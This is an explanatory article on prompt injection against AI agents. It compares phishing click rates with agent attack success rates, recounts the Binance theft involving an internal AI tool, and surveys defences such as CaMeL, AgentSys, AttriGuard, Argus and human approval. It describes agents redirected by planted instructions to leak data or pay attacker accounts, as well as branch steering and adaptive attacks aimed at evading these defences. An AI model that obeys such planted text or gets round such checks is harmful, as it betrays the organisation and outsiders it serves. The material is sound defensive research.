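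Click rates also vary over time and between employees. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) followed one organisation's employees through 12 months of simulated phishing, with immediate feedback for anyone who fell for a message. The success rate of the fake attacks was 8.5% in January, fell to 2.8% in August and averaged 4.2% in the last quarter. Over the whole year, at least 35.5% of the employees fell for a message. New employees accounted for about a quarter of the successful attacks during hiring periods, although they made up less than a tenth of the workforce.

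The study credits the training with cutting susceptibility by 52% within six to eight months, which may overstate its effect. The August low could partly reflect holidays, since many emails that arrived while people were away went unread or were left until they returned. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of training from a change in how convincing the emails were.

A randomised trial gives a better test, and its result was much less encouraging. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a US healthcare organisation over eight months. Trained employees failed less often than untrained ones, but by an average of under two percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update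 a password, while about 31% clicked on a supposed change to holiday policy.

The type of training may matter too. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment with 355 university students and staff, in which mindfulness training reduced susceptibility to phishing more than extra training in rules did. The experiment was small compared with the healthcare trial, and it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

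Fewer organisations publish how many employees report a suspicious message. In the simulations covered by Verizon's 2024 edition, 20% of people reported the fake email, and 11% of those who clicked also reported it. According to the security firm DomainTools, the 2025 edition found that training people to report had a positive effect. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks and the case it makes for measuring reports and leaked passwords as well as clicks. *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* (Pogorelec, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from a report by the training firm Pistachio. Both articles appeared on the same day and probably describe the same data.

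### Why a click rate is not an attack success rate

The 1.4% click rate and an agent's attack success rate count different events, so comparing them does not show whether the employee or the agent is safer.

| | Click rate in a phishing simulation | Attack success rate in an agent test |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | Usually a click on a link | Usually a completed harmful action, such as sending out private data |
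| Who or what is counted | Usually everyone who received the email, including people who never opened it | Attempts or scenarios, often chosen so that the agent always reads the attack |
| Who writes the attack | The employer or a training firm, often from a template | Often a skilled tester or another model |
| Number of tries | Usually one per campaign | Up to 200 or more per scenario |
| What happens next | The person may still refuse to enter a password | The harm has already happened in the simulation |

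Most of these differences make the agent test harsher than the phishing test, but the first makes it more lenient. An employee who clicks a link and then closes the page counts as a failure, while an agent that starts the attacker's task and gives up usually counts as a successful defence.

Both rates also depend heavily on the attacker, so neither the employees nor the model had a single failure rate. The healthcare trial's click rate varied many times over between emails, and the success rate in Anthropic's coding tests of Opus 5 changed when the attacking model was stronger.

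A fair comparison would give employees and agents the same inbox, work and malicious messages. It would measure how often private data left the organisation, how long that took and how often someone raised the alarm.

### Clicks and second thoughts

A phishing email has no effect until an employee does something, such as opening a file or typing in a password. The employee can refuse at that point, and most security training teaches people to do so. When an AI agent reads the employee's email, an attack may not need the employee to click anything, as EchoLeak showed.

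People can also help limit the damage after they have been deceived. If the clerk types a password into a fake login page in the morning and realises over lunch that the page looked wrong, a call to the security team might get the password changed before the attacker uses it. For this reason, Verizon advises organisations to make such reports "as painless as possible".

An agent rarely reconsiders what it has read in this way, because the program stops running the model once the task is finished. It can raise a warning while it works, as some models did in the trial of instructions from the open web. But a warning in the clerk's chat window doesn't reach the security team unless someone has set up a way to forward it, and the clerk may mistake it for a technical message and ignore it.

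This matters most when an attacker writes to many people at once. If 500 employees receive the same phishing email and 1.4% click, about seven will click, and the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 1,000. But at a reporting rate of 20%, about 100 people would also report the email, and the security team could delete it from the other inboxes. If 500 agents read a planted instruction, there may be no reports.

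The advantage is smaller in a targeted attack. If the attacker writes only to the clerk, only one person might click the link or report the message, and the clerk will most likely do neither.

### Practising on a copy

A phisher can't rent a copy of the clerk to test emails on. They can read the clerk's public profiles, identify the manufacturer's suppliers and learn from other victims which kinds of message work. But they have to try the finished email on the real clerk, and a clumsy attempt may alert the whole office.

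Someone attacking the clerk's agent can practise on a private copy, as Zhang and colleagues' email attacker did, without the manufacturer seeing the failed attempts. But the copy may not match the manufacturer's setup, and a model update can stop an attack that worked the week before. Practice helps most against widely sold products run with default settings, and many organisations run their agents this way.

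The agents in one organisation also tend to share a model, so a planted instruction that works on one may work on many. Employees' responses to the same message vary more, because one clerk may know the supplier's voice while another may be in a hurry or on holiday. A single email can still fool many employees, as the holiday-policy email did, but more than two thirds of its recipients did not fall for it.

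### Access and records

A new employee usually gets access bit by bit, as a manager learns what the job requires. An agent can get all of a clerk's access in a minute, when the clerk approves a connection to the mailbox, and nobody has to check whether the agent needs ten years of old mail.

The clerk and the agent may have the same permissions but not the same knowledge. The clerk knows that the manufacturer never tells one supplier what another charges, even if no rule in the finance system prevents it. Much of an organisation's security depends on unwritten knowledge like this. An agent can draw only on its training and its context, and a planted instruction is part of that context.

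After a phishing attack, the attacker often logs in with the stolen password from an unfamiliar computer or country, which security software may notice. A redirected agent uses its normal account from its normal server. As Malik points out, there may be no malicious software or strange login to set off an alert. The manufacturer's mail log would show that the clerk's account sent a message to a supplier, which happens every day.

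In principle, though, agents can leave far better records than people do. A program can save every tool call and the context that led to it, so an investigator could find the email that came just before the agent looked up the rival's prices, whereas there is no such record of what the clerk was thinking. Malik says that most organisations don't yet keep logs that detailed. KnowBe4 has an interest in this claim because it sells a product for the purpose, but Cline's developers couldn't establish from their records who took their publishing token.

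Some agents leave the organisation no records. Verizon found that 67% of people who used AI services on company computers did so through accounts the company didn't manage. The employee or the supplier would hold any log of what those services read and did.

Redirected agents may also be hard to find in breach statistics. Verizon's category for attacks on people has the note "No AI chatbots allowed", so a steady count of phishing victims would be a poor guide to how often attackers deceive agents.

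### Where agents are easier to protect

An organisation can attack its own agent thousands of times before giving it any real work, and repeat the tests overnight whenever the model or the tools change. The agent won't remember earlier tests, whereas an employee who received 200 fake phishing emails a day would soon distrust everything in the inbox, and the employer would learn very little. Employees also leave, and their replacements need training from the beginning.

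Repairs can also be fast when the maker installs them on its own servers. Organisations are much slower when they have to install a fix themselves. Verizon found that the median time to completely fix a software flaw that attackers were already known to exploit was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. Only 26% of those flaws were completely fixed.

No update has removed the underlying weakness, so quick fixes help less than they would for an ordinary software flaw. Updates can still improve a model more than training can improve a workforce. Training in the healthcare trial changed the failure rate by less than two percentage points, while models have sometimes improved severalfold between versions on the same set of attacks.

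The greatest advantage is probably that an organisation can deny an agent permissions without offending anyone. The manufacturer could give its agent access to one supplier's invoices for ten minutes and then revoke it. A clerk would find the job impossible under such restrictions and would probably take them as an accusation.

Organisations don't often use this advantage, partly because working out the right permissions is tedious. Verizon examined weak passwords and excessive permissions in the cloud systems of companies' suppliers, and found that fixing half the problems took almost eight months. It calls deciding what each account needs "almost impossible" under normal time pressure. Those findings concern existing cloud accounts in general, but Verizon says service and machine accounts deserve special attention because agents are likely to use them.

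### The Binance theft

Employees and AI tools can also fail in the same attack. On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in digital assets from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the incident report Binance published five days later.

The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets searched online for a developer tool and downloaded a tampered copy. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer's job was and who the engineer worked with.

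In September the attackers used a recruitment site to contact a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. One of them posed as a project director at an invented company. After several interviews, including a video call with a supposed chief executive, they asked the engineer to download a coding test that contained malicious software. Months earlier, Verizon had described the same method as a way for espionage groups to get harmful code onto an employee's computer.

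On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two more wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers from Binance's wallets. In the first four minutes, the script emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP. The attackers then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies.

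The script, not the AI tool, moved the money. Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) adds that Binance's report is preliminary and doesn't establish that an AI system planned or carried out the theft on its own. The published accounts also don't mention a planted instruction in a web page, email or document.

Published accounts give little detail about how the attackers abused the tool and leave several possibilities open. The attackers controlled an engineer's computer, so they may have typed requests to the tool as that engineer. In that case, the tool acted on instructions from someone who appeared to be an authorised user, which is closer to the use of a stolen password than to indirect prompt injection. They might also have put text somewhere the tool would read it, or used the tool's own access without involving its model.

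Ori Segal, chief executive of the security firm Cybore, considers the victim's AI tool the only new element in the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he said the novelty is "not that the attacker had AI. It is that the victim did". The other steps relied on older methods, including a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and Segal said none of them needed a model.

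That description of the attack seems right, but it doesn't show how much the tool helped. Attackers who already controlled one developer's computer might have reached the next two without it. If the tool had broad access to other developers' systems, it may have saved the attackers days of searching or given them a route they otherwise lacked. Outsiders can't judge this unless Binance publishes what the tool could reach and what the attackers asked it to do.

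Segal also pointed out that an employee who becomes suspicious of a coding test has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to having interviewed elsewhere on a company laptop. Segal had no information that this happened at Binance, but suggests that employers promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake. An agent has no job to protect and nothing to be embarrassed about, so an organisation that keeps the agent's logs can learn more about what happened from them than from a frightened employee.

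*Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that after the theft, Binance rebuilt systems and cancelled credentials linked to the affected engineers. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted, though not necessarily recovered. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied it.

### Who answers for a redirected agent

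The person who plants an instruction to steal data or money is the most obvious one to blame, but victims often can't identify or reach them. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses itself. When an agent is redirected, the practical question is how to divide the loss among the organisation that runs it, the employee whose account it uses, the companies that made it and the outsiders it harms.

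In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ruled on a simpler version of this question. It ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

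Nobody had attacked that chatbot, and a small-claims decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere. An organisation whose agent obeyed a stranger could argue that it was a victim too. But if the accounts agent sent a supplier a false payment promise from the clerk's real address, the supplier would have no way to know it was false, and the manufacturer chose to let the agent write in the company's name. It would be hard to justify leaving the supplier with the loss.

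Data protection law also places responsibility first on the organisation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to take appropriate measures to protect the personal data they control, with no exception for data that an AI agent sent out. An organisation must normally report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, but it may not notice for months if a redirected agent's actions look like routine work in the logs.

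*Deliverance AI’s CEO says no agent platform can stop every hijacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports a warning from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority that companies building agents may need its authorisation. Such a requirement would determine who may offer certain agents and under what supervision, but it wouldn't by itself determine who pays when an authorised agent follows a planted instruction.

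Mick McNeil is the chief executive of Deliverance AI, which sells banks a system for controlling agents. He says that banks stay accountable when their agents fail, and that no supplier "can honestly promise to catch every injection". These claims suit a supplier because they leave most of the risk with the customer. But the bank decides what its agent can reach, and it is usually in the best position to limit the damage.

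A maker has a weaker claim that its customers accepted the risk if it knew about a specific flaw and didn't warn them. Customers can't inspect a model's training, and they may not hear about a weakness if the maker publishes no advisory, as happened with the coding agents that exposed secrets on GitHub.

McNeil's system can require a named person to approve important steps, which gives an organisation someone to question, or blame, when a payment goes wrong. But if a clerk has to approve 200 actions a day and sees only the agent's own summary of each, the clerk's name on a fraudulent payment is very little evidence of who could have prevented it.

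If the agent can send email without approval, the logs may list the clerk as the sender of a message the clerk never saw, written in response to an instruction the clerk never read. An employer has much less reason to discipline someone who asked an approved agent to answer a supplier's email than someone who ignored a warning or connected a prohibited agent.

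## Limiting what a redirected agent can do

If a redirected agent can't do much damage, the organisation has less to argue about after an attack. Training and input filters make redirection rarer, but David C advises planning for the attacks that still get through. Defences against those attacks limit the consequences of the model's mistakes without changing the model.

### Fewer permissions

The simplest restriction is to give the agent its own account instead of the clerk's. The agent could then read invoices but not release payments, and it could work from a shared supplier mailbox instead of the clerk's personal one. An instruction to reset the clerk's passwords would fail, because the reset messages would go to a mailbox the agent can't open. The logs would show whether the clerk or the agent had acted, and the security team could switch off the agent without locking out the clerk.

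Access can also last for a single task. When the clerk asks for a reply to the packaging supplier, the program could issue a key that opens only that supplier's invoices, allows one email to the address on file and expires after ten minutes. The attempt to steal a rival's prices would fail because the key doesn't open the rival's records. But a planted instruction could still make the agent promise the supplier a false payment date, since the task requires permission to write to the supplier about payment.

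One way to decide which tools a task needs is to have the model choose them from the user's request before it reads anything else. The program then disables all the others. When Wen and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, it prevented almost three quarters of the attacks that had worked on the undefended agent, and the agent completed only two percentage points fewer of its ordinary tasks. That is a good result for a simple measure, although the test used a fixed set of attacks. The method can't stop an attack that uses only the tools the task requires.

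### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta published a rule of thumb called the Agents Rule of Two. It lists three properties an agent may have:

- it processes input that an attacker could have written
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world

An agent should have no more than two of these within one session. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent, or the organisation should have another reliable way to check its actions. The list resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, except that the last item here also covers making changes.

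The accounts agent has all three properties, so under the rule it shouldn't answer suppliers unsupervised. The manufacturer could split the work so that the agent reads a supplier's email in one session and updates the finance system in another, which starts with an empty context. This helps only if no outside text reaches the second session. If the agent saves a note about the email and reads it in the next session, the note brings the supplier's words into that session.

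The rule is quick to apply, but it treats very different agents alike. Under it, an agent that can open one invoice has access to private data, just as an agent that can open every invoice does. An agent with only two of the properties can also do harm. One that reads public comments and updates a company's website, for example, needs no private data to publish a scam. The rule is most useful for finding agents that need closer attention, and the organisation still has to narrow the permissions of the rest.

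### Planning before reading

An agent can keep more of its permissions if outside text cannot influence how it uses them. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on today's models can guarantee this, so they describe six designs for agents with narrower jobs.

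| Design | How it works | What outside text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing the model chooses |
| Plan then execute | The model settles its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text | The details of those calls, such as the wording of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate, powerless model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that one document |
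| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another model without tools reads outside text and stores its results where the planner can't see them | The stored results |
| Code then execute | The model writes a short program that calls tools and sends outside text to models without tools | The values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request from the context once it is no longer needed | Later steps, if hostile text arrives by another route; this design mainly guards against attacks in the request itself |

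Suppose an agent must find this month's invoices among a set of files and email them to the accounts department. A planted instruction in one file could make an ordinary agent search for other documents and send the attacker a message. In the map-reduce version, a separate model checks each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. The most an attacker can do with a planted instruction is get that file treated as an invoice, which they could also do by sending a fake one.

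CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, develops the dual LLM and code-then-execute designs furthest. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A planning model sees the user's request but no outside text, and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A reading model with no tools extracts facts from emails and web pages. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

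The interpreter also labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against the organisation's rules. A fixed plan stops planted instructions from adding steps, and the labels deal with false or private data in the planned steps.

### Paying an invoice

Suppose the clerk tells such an agent to pay the invoice that the packaging supplier emailed today. An attacker has sent an email that appears to come from the supplier. It contains the attacker's bank details and a planted instruction to forward the manufacturer's list of suppliers.

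| Step | What happens | What the attacker's email can affect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planning model reads the clerk's request and writes a plan: fetch today's email from the supplier, extract the amount and bank account, make the payment | Nothing, because the model hasn't seen the email |
| 2 | The interpreter fetches the email and labels it as outside text | Nothing |
| 3 | The reading model extracts the amount and the bank account | Both values |
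| 4 | The interpreter stores the two values with the same label | Nothing further |
| 5 | The interpreter reaches the payment, checks the labels and refuses | Whether the payment goes ahead |

The instruction to forward the supplier list fails because the plan has no step for it. The reading model may be entirely taken in, but it can't send anything. The false bank details get as far as step 5, where a rule about payments stops them. Nikolaou and colleagues write this rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over the course of a program:

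AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

AG means "at every point in every possible run". Whenever the plan calls the payment tool, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from an untrusted source.

The same rule would refuse a genuine invoice, so the agent needs a better plan. The finance system already holds a list of approved invoices and the supplier's bank details, which staff checked when they first dealt with the supplier. The planning model can take the supplier's name from the clerk's request, look up that supplier's approved invoices and pay the one that is due, so that no value in the payment comes from the email.

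The interpreter would also refuse if the agent took only the invoice number from the email and looked up everything else. Under the labelling that Nikolaou and colleagues use, anything derived from an outside value inherits that value's label. The rule is this strict because whoever provides the number chooses which invoice gets paid. If the supplier has several unpaid invoices, the agent should ask the clerk to choose.

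This plan depends on a record that outsiders can't change. If suppliers can edit their own bank details through a portal, the finance system's records need the outside label too. If a new supplier's bank details appear only in an email, no plan satisfies the rule. Somebody then has to confirm the details another way, perhaps by calling a number they already trust. Many accounts departments already do this.

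CaMeL refuses the payment only when the plan reaches it, and the agent may have done a lot of work by then. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the plan runs. If the plan would break a rule, the check returns that rule to the planning model so that it can write another plan. The check sometimes rejects a safe plan because it simplifies loops to cover every way they could run.

### What separation costs

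CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Other researchers, testing it as a rival to their own systems, found that it reduced task completion much more. A study by He and colleagues measured a fall from 57.61% to 38.04% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 59.78% to 36.96% with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. No attack succeeded against CaMeL with either model. Tasks with Gemini took an average of 165 seconds with CaMeL, compared with 11 without it.

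Researchers may put less effort into setting up a competitor's system than their own, which could explain part of the difference. The choice of model probably matters too, because writing a complete program in advance is harder than choosing one step at a time.

Work on a graphical desktop is even harder to plan in advance, because the planning model has to write the plan before the screen's contents are known. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the model write a branch for each situation it could predict, such as a pop-up window or a failed click. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks.

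The paper's headline result is that this agent keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance, measured on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence. The defended agent completed 62 of these tasks when it had five attempts at each, but only 31 on the first attempt. The lower figure better reflects what an employee would experience when running a task once.

Foerster and colleagues also found a weakness they call branch steering. An attacker who controls part of the screen can cause the reading model to misidentify what is there, so that the interpreter takes a branch written for another situation. The attacker can't add a step to the plan but can influence which of its steps run. Two demonstrations got past the extra checks the researchers tried. Data labels help little here, because a click at a given screen position has no fixed meaning that a rule could refer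 to.

AgentSys, built by Wen and colleagues, is less strict than CaMeL to allow more flexibility. Its main agent chooses one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does, but never receives raw outside text. Before each tool call, it specifies the fields it needs, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent reads the result and returns only those fields, and a program checks the format.

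If the worker tries to call another tool that could change something, a checking model first compares the call with the user's request. The checking model receives the earlier tool calls but not their results. If it rejects the call, the system removes anything resembling an instruction from the text and lets the worker try again a limited number of times.

The table gives Wen and colleagues' results for several defences on AgentDojo, all tested with GPT-4o-mini and the same fixed attack. Progent checks each tool call against a set of permissions, and IsolateGPT runs each application in its own closed environment.

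| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.54% | 30.66% |
| Tools chosen in advance | 61.53% | 8.34% |
| Progent | 63.42% | 7.17% |
| CaMeL | 29.97% | 0% |
| IsolateGPT | 6.25% | 0% |
| AgentSys | 64.36% | 0.78% |

IsolateGPT's perfect security score means little, because the agent completed only one task in 16. With AgentSys, the agent completed slightly more tasks than it did with no defence, perhaps because the model works better with a shorter context. AgentSys processed about four times as much text as the undefended agent, and CaMeL processed more than seven times as much.

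Wen and colleagues also tested AgentSys against adaptive attackers. An automated attacker that revised its text after each failure succeeded 2.06% of the time overall and 6.94% in the banking scenarios. A returned field can still contain the attacker's words, and a false value can have the right format. In the invoice example, AgentSys could return the attacker's account number because it is a valid account number. The main agent could then pay that account, because the checking model examines only the calls that workers make, whereas CaMeL's label would stop the payment.

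### Testing why the agent acts

Other systems leave the agent's design unchanged and check each tool call before it runs. AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, tests whether a call results from the user's request or from something the agent has read. It runs the model a second time with the same request and the same earlier actions, but with the outside text rewritten to weaken its commands. For instance, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says someone should send the report. If the model still makes an equivalent call, AttriGuard allows it. Otherwise, it blocks the call and reminds the agent of the user's task.

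He and colleagues define the quantity they would ideally measure as the control effect of the outside text on a tool call c:

CEₜ(c) = log pₜ(c) − log pₜ⁽⁰⁾(c).

Here pₜ(c) is the probability that the model makes the call at step t after reading the original text, and pₜ⁽⁰⁾(c) is the probability if that text could still inform the model but not steer it. A value near zero means the request alone accounts for the call. Commercial models don't usually provide these probabilities, so AttriGuard instead checks whether the call appears again in the second run.

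When the accounts agent answers the packaging supplier, it would probably look up the supplier's invoice in both runs. It would look up a rival's prices only in the run where the email's commands weren't weakened, so AttriGuard would block that call. Small differences in how the calls are worded don't matter, because a second model judges whether two calls serve the same purpose.

None of four fixed attacks succeeded against AttriGuard on any of the four models tested. The agents completed about 3% fewer ordinary tasks on average, although the drop was roughly 20% for Llama on travel tasks. These tasks can require up to 18 tool calls, and each extra call is another chance for the two runs to differ for reasons unrelated to an attack. Tasks took about three times as long as without the defence.

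He et al. tested AttriGuard against an adaptive attacker, which had a description of the defence, feedback on blocked calls and 200 attempts at each of 61 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 6.56% of scenarios with Gemini and 9.84% with Llama. Against three other defences on Gemini, it succeeded in between 29.51% and 81.97% of scenarios. Raising the limit to 500 attempts did not change its success rate against AttriGuard.

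Every successful attack aimed to get the agent to visit a particular website. Visiting a page that offers more information can look like a sensible part of the user's task, so the model may do it even after AttriGuard has weakened the text. These results are more reassuring about crude theft than about attacks that resemble ordinary work.

The tests also left out cases that the method can't handle. If a user tells the agent to do whatever a file says, the user has asked for the resulting actions, so AttriGuard has no basis for blocking them. The same applies if the user tells the agent to pay whichever account an invoice names. From 944 attack scenarios, He and colleagues removed 62 that were of this kind or needed no tool call. AttriGuard also wouldn't prevent a false summary.

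*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) likewise reruns a step with cleaned content to see whether the proposed action changes. If it does, the system keeps the useful facts, revises the action and continues the task. No fixed attack succeeded in the main tests, and agents completed an average of 76.10% of tasks while under attack. The zero success rate doesn't cover attackers who know the defence, because the researchers examined adaptive attacks separately.

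### Enforcement in the operating system

A coding agent can run almost any command, so checking its tool calls by name reveals little about what they will do. But every command has to go through the operating system to open a file, start a program or connect to another computer. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, a defence that works at this level on Linux. An organisation can add it without changing the agent or the model.

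Argus turns the user's request into a list of files and network addresses, and specifies what the agent may do to each. If a developer asks the agent to fix a failing test, Argus lets routine reading and editing within the project go ahead. It holds riskier operations, such as sending data or deleting an older file, until it has checked them against the list. A separate language model judges the cases that the list doesn't settle.

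Argus also tracks programs that have read passwords or keys. If a planted instruction makes the agent read a cloud password and then start an upload, Argus holds the upload and ends only the program attempting it. The agent learns that the command failed and can continue with the test. After ten such interventions, Argus ends the whole session.

Kashyap and colleagues ran 126 attack scenarios five times each and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once.

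| Model | Attack success without Argus | With Argus | False alarms in harmless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

On average, Argus reduced the attack success rate by 28.6 percentage points and the share of completed tasks by only 0.7 points, but more than a third of the attacks on two of the models still worked. It did best against attacks that ran unusual commands, stopping all of them with GPT-5.1. With the same model, it stopped only 20% of attacks that misused web searches, which look much like ordinary searches at the operating-system level.

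The evidence on adaptive attackers is limited. Six scenarios contained attacks aimed at Argus's own rules, and half of them succeeded on every model except Opus 4.7. The researchers wrote these attacks in advance, so the test doesn't show what an attacker who learned from each failure could do. The attacker tried to switch Argus off in another 15 scenarios and failed in all of them.

Kashyap and colleagues also tested CaMeL with GPT-5.1. It completed 77.0% of tasks and stopped 54.8% of attacks, a far smaller share than on AgentDojo. CaMeL trusts the user's own request, which contained the attack in 15 of the 126 scenarios, but this can explain only part of the shortfall. CaMeL's rules probably also work less well when an agent does everything through one general tool for running commands, so a design that protects an accounts agent well may be a poor choice for a coding agent.

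Argus monitors activity on the computer where the agent runs, so if the accounts agent works through online mail and finance services, a theft of supplier prices could look like another normal connection to the mail service. Argus also can't trace an attack from one independent agent to another.

### Asking a person

Human approval makes most sense for actions that are hard to reverse or that affect people outside the organisation. For the manufacturer, these would include payments, changes to bank details, deletions and messages to addresses the agent hasn't used before. Looking up an invoice rarely needs approval if the agent can open only the right supplier's records.

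Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise against exempting internal email from user review, even though it doesn't take data out of the organisation, because a redirected agent could ask an employee to approve a dangerous change or ignore a security alert. They think reviewing messages is a fairly light burden in a desktop mail program, where the user can see the whole text, but much harder through a voice assistant.

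A reviewer also has to understand what the action will do. Few clerks could judge a computer command, and even an attentive person may miss private data hidden in a message that reads normally. So ordinary software, not the agent, should produce the approval screen. The screen should show the actual recipient, amount and attachments, and flag anything unusual, such as a bank account that differs from the one on file.

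People who see too many approval requests stop reading them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. Experienced Claude Code users approved everything automatically in more than 40% of sessions, which fits this warning.

Requiring approval also slows the agent down. A clerk who approves 200 actions a day, at 30 seconds each, spends an hour and 40 minutes on approvals. An agent that handles mail overnight has to wait until morning whenever it needs permission. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of defences, treats this dependence on people as a drawback in its own right, because the agent is no longer fully automatic.

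One compromise is to consult the user only when an automatic check flags an action. CaMeL can prompt the user about an action that breaks a rule, and He and colleagues suggest doing the same for calls that AttriGuard flags. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) proposes risk tiers, with lighter checks for routine actions than for sensitive ones.

Even then, a large organisation would get many requests. AgentSentry raised false alarms in 2.06% to 5.15% of harmless cases. At those rates, 500 agents each handling 60 tasks a day would raise about 620 to 1,550 false alarms daily. Reviewers would soon expect every alarm to be false, so the organisation would probably have to reserve human review for the most serious flagged actions and block the rest.

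### Official guidance

Government advice puts more weight on permissions and supervision than on detecting attacks. In 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) published joint advice on agentic AI. They recommend starting with low-risk tasks, giving agents no more access than they need and keeping people in charge of actions with serious consequences.

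The US standards agency NIST is working on more detailed rules. It has proposed versions of its general catalogue of security controls for organisations that use AI agents, with separate versions for single agents and teams of agents. NIST is also examining how organisations should identify agents and authorise what they do. Most of the permission limits described above require each agent to have its own identity, because a finance system can't restrict an agent that it can't distinguish from the clerk.

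Google combines several protections in Workspace, its package of email and office software. Classifiers scan email and files for planted instructions, and additional standing instructions tell the model to keep to the user's task. Ordinary software removes suspicious links and blocks external images, which closes the kind of route that EchoLeak used. The user has to confirm certain risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event. If the classifiers miss an attack, the other protections may still prevent harm.

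The agencies and Google agree that no single protection is enough and that a person should confirm the most serious actions. The agencies can also tell an organisation not to use agents for a task at all, as David C does when the remaining risk is too high. It is harder for Google to ask this, because its settings have to suit millions of customers, most of whom want the assistant to read their mail.

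Critics think the strictest designs take away the reason for having an agent. He et al. call CaMeL's planning "static" and "blind" because the planning model can't respond to what the agent finds. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* reports that most defences can't support tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads. If a supplier's email asks for a copy of last year's contract as well as a payment date, a fixed plan to send the date has no step for the contract.

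Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect much less loss for an email assistant, because they think the choice and order of its actions should very rarely depend on untrusted text. Foerster and colleagues also found that many desktop tasks were more predictable than they had seemed. Both views can be right because they concern different work. A request for a payment date is predictable even though the invoice number isn't, so a plan can leave a gap for the number, but a request to deal with everything in the inbox can't be planned this way.

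The manufacturer could go through a month of supplier email and count the messages that a few fixed plans would have handled. If most are questions about payment dates, a restricted agent could answer those and pass the rest to the clerk. If most need individual responses, the manufacturer would get more from an agent that reads freely and only drafts replies.
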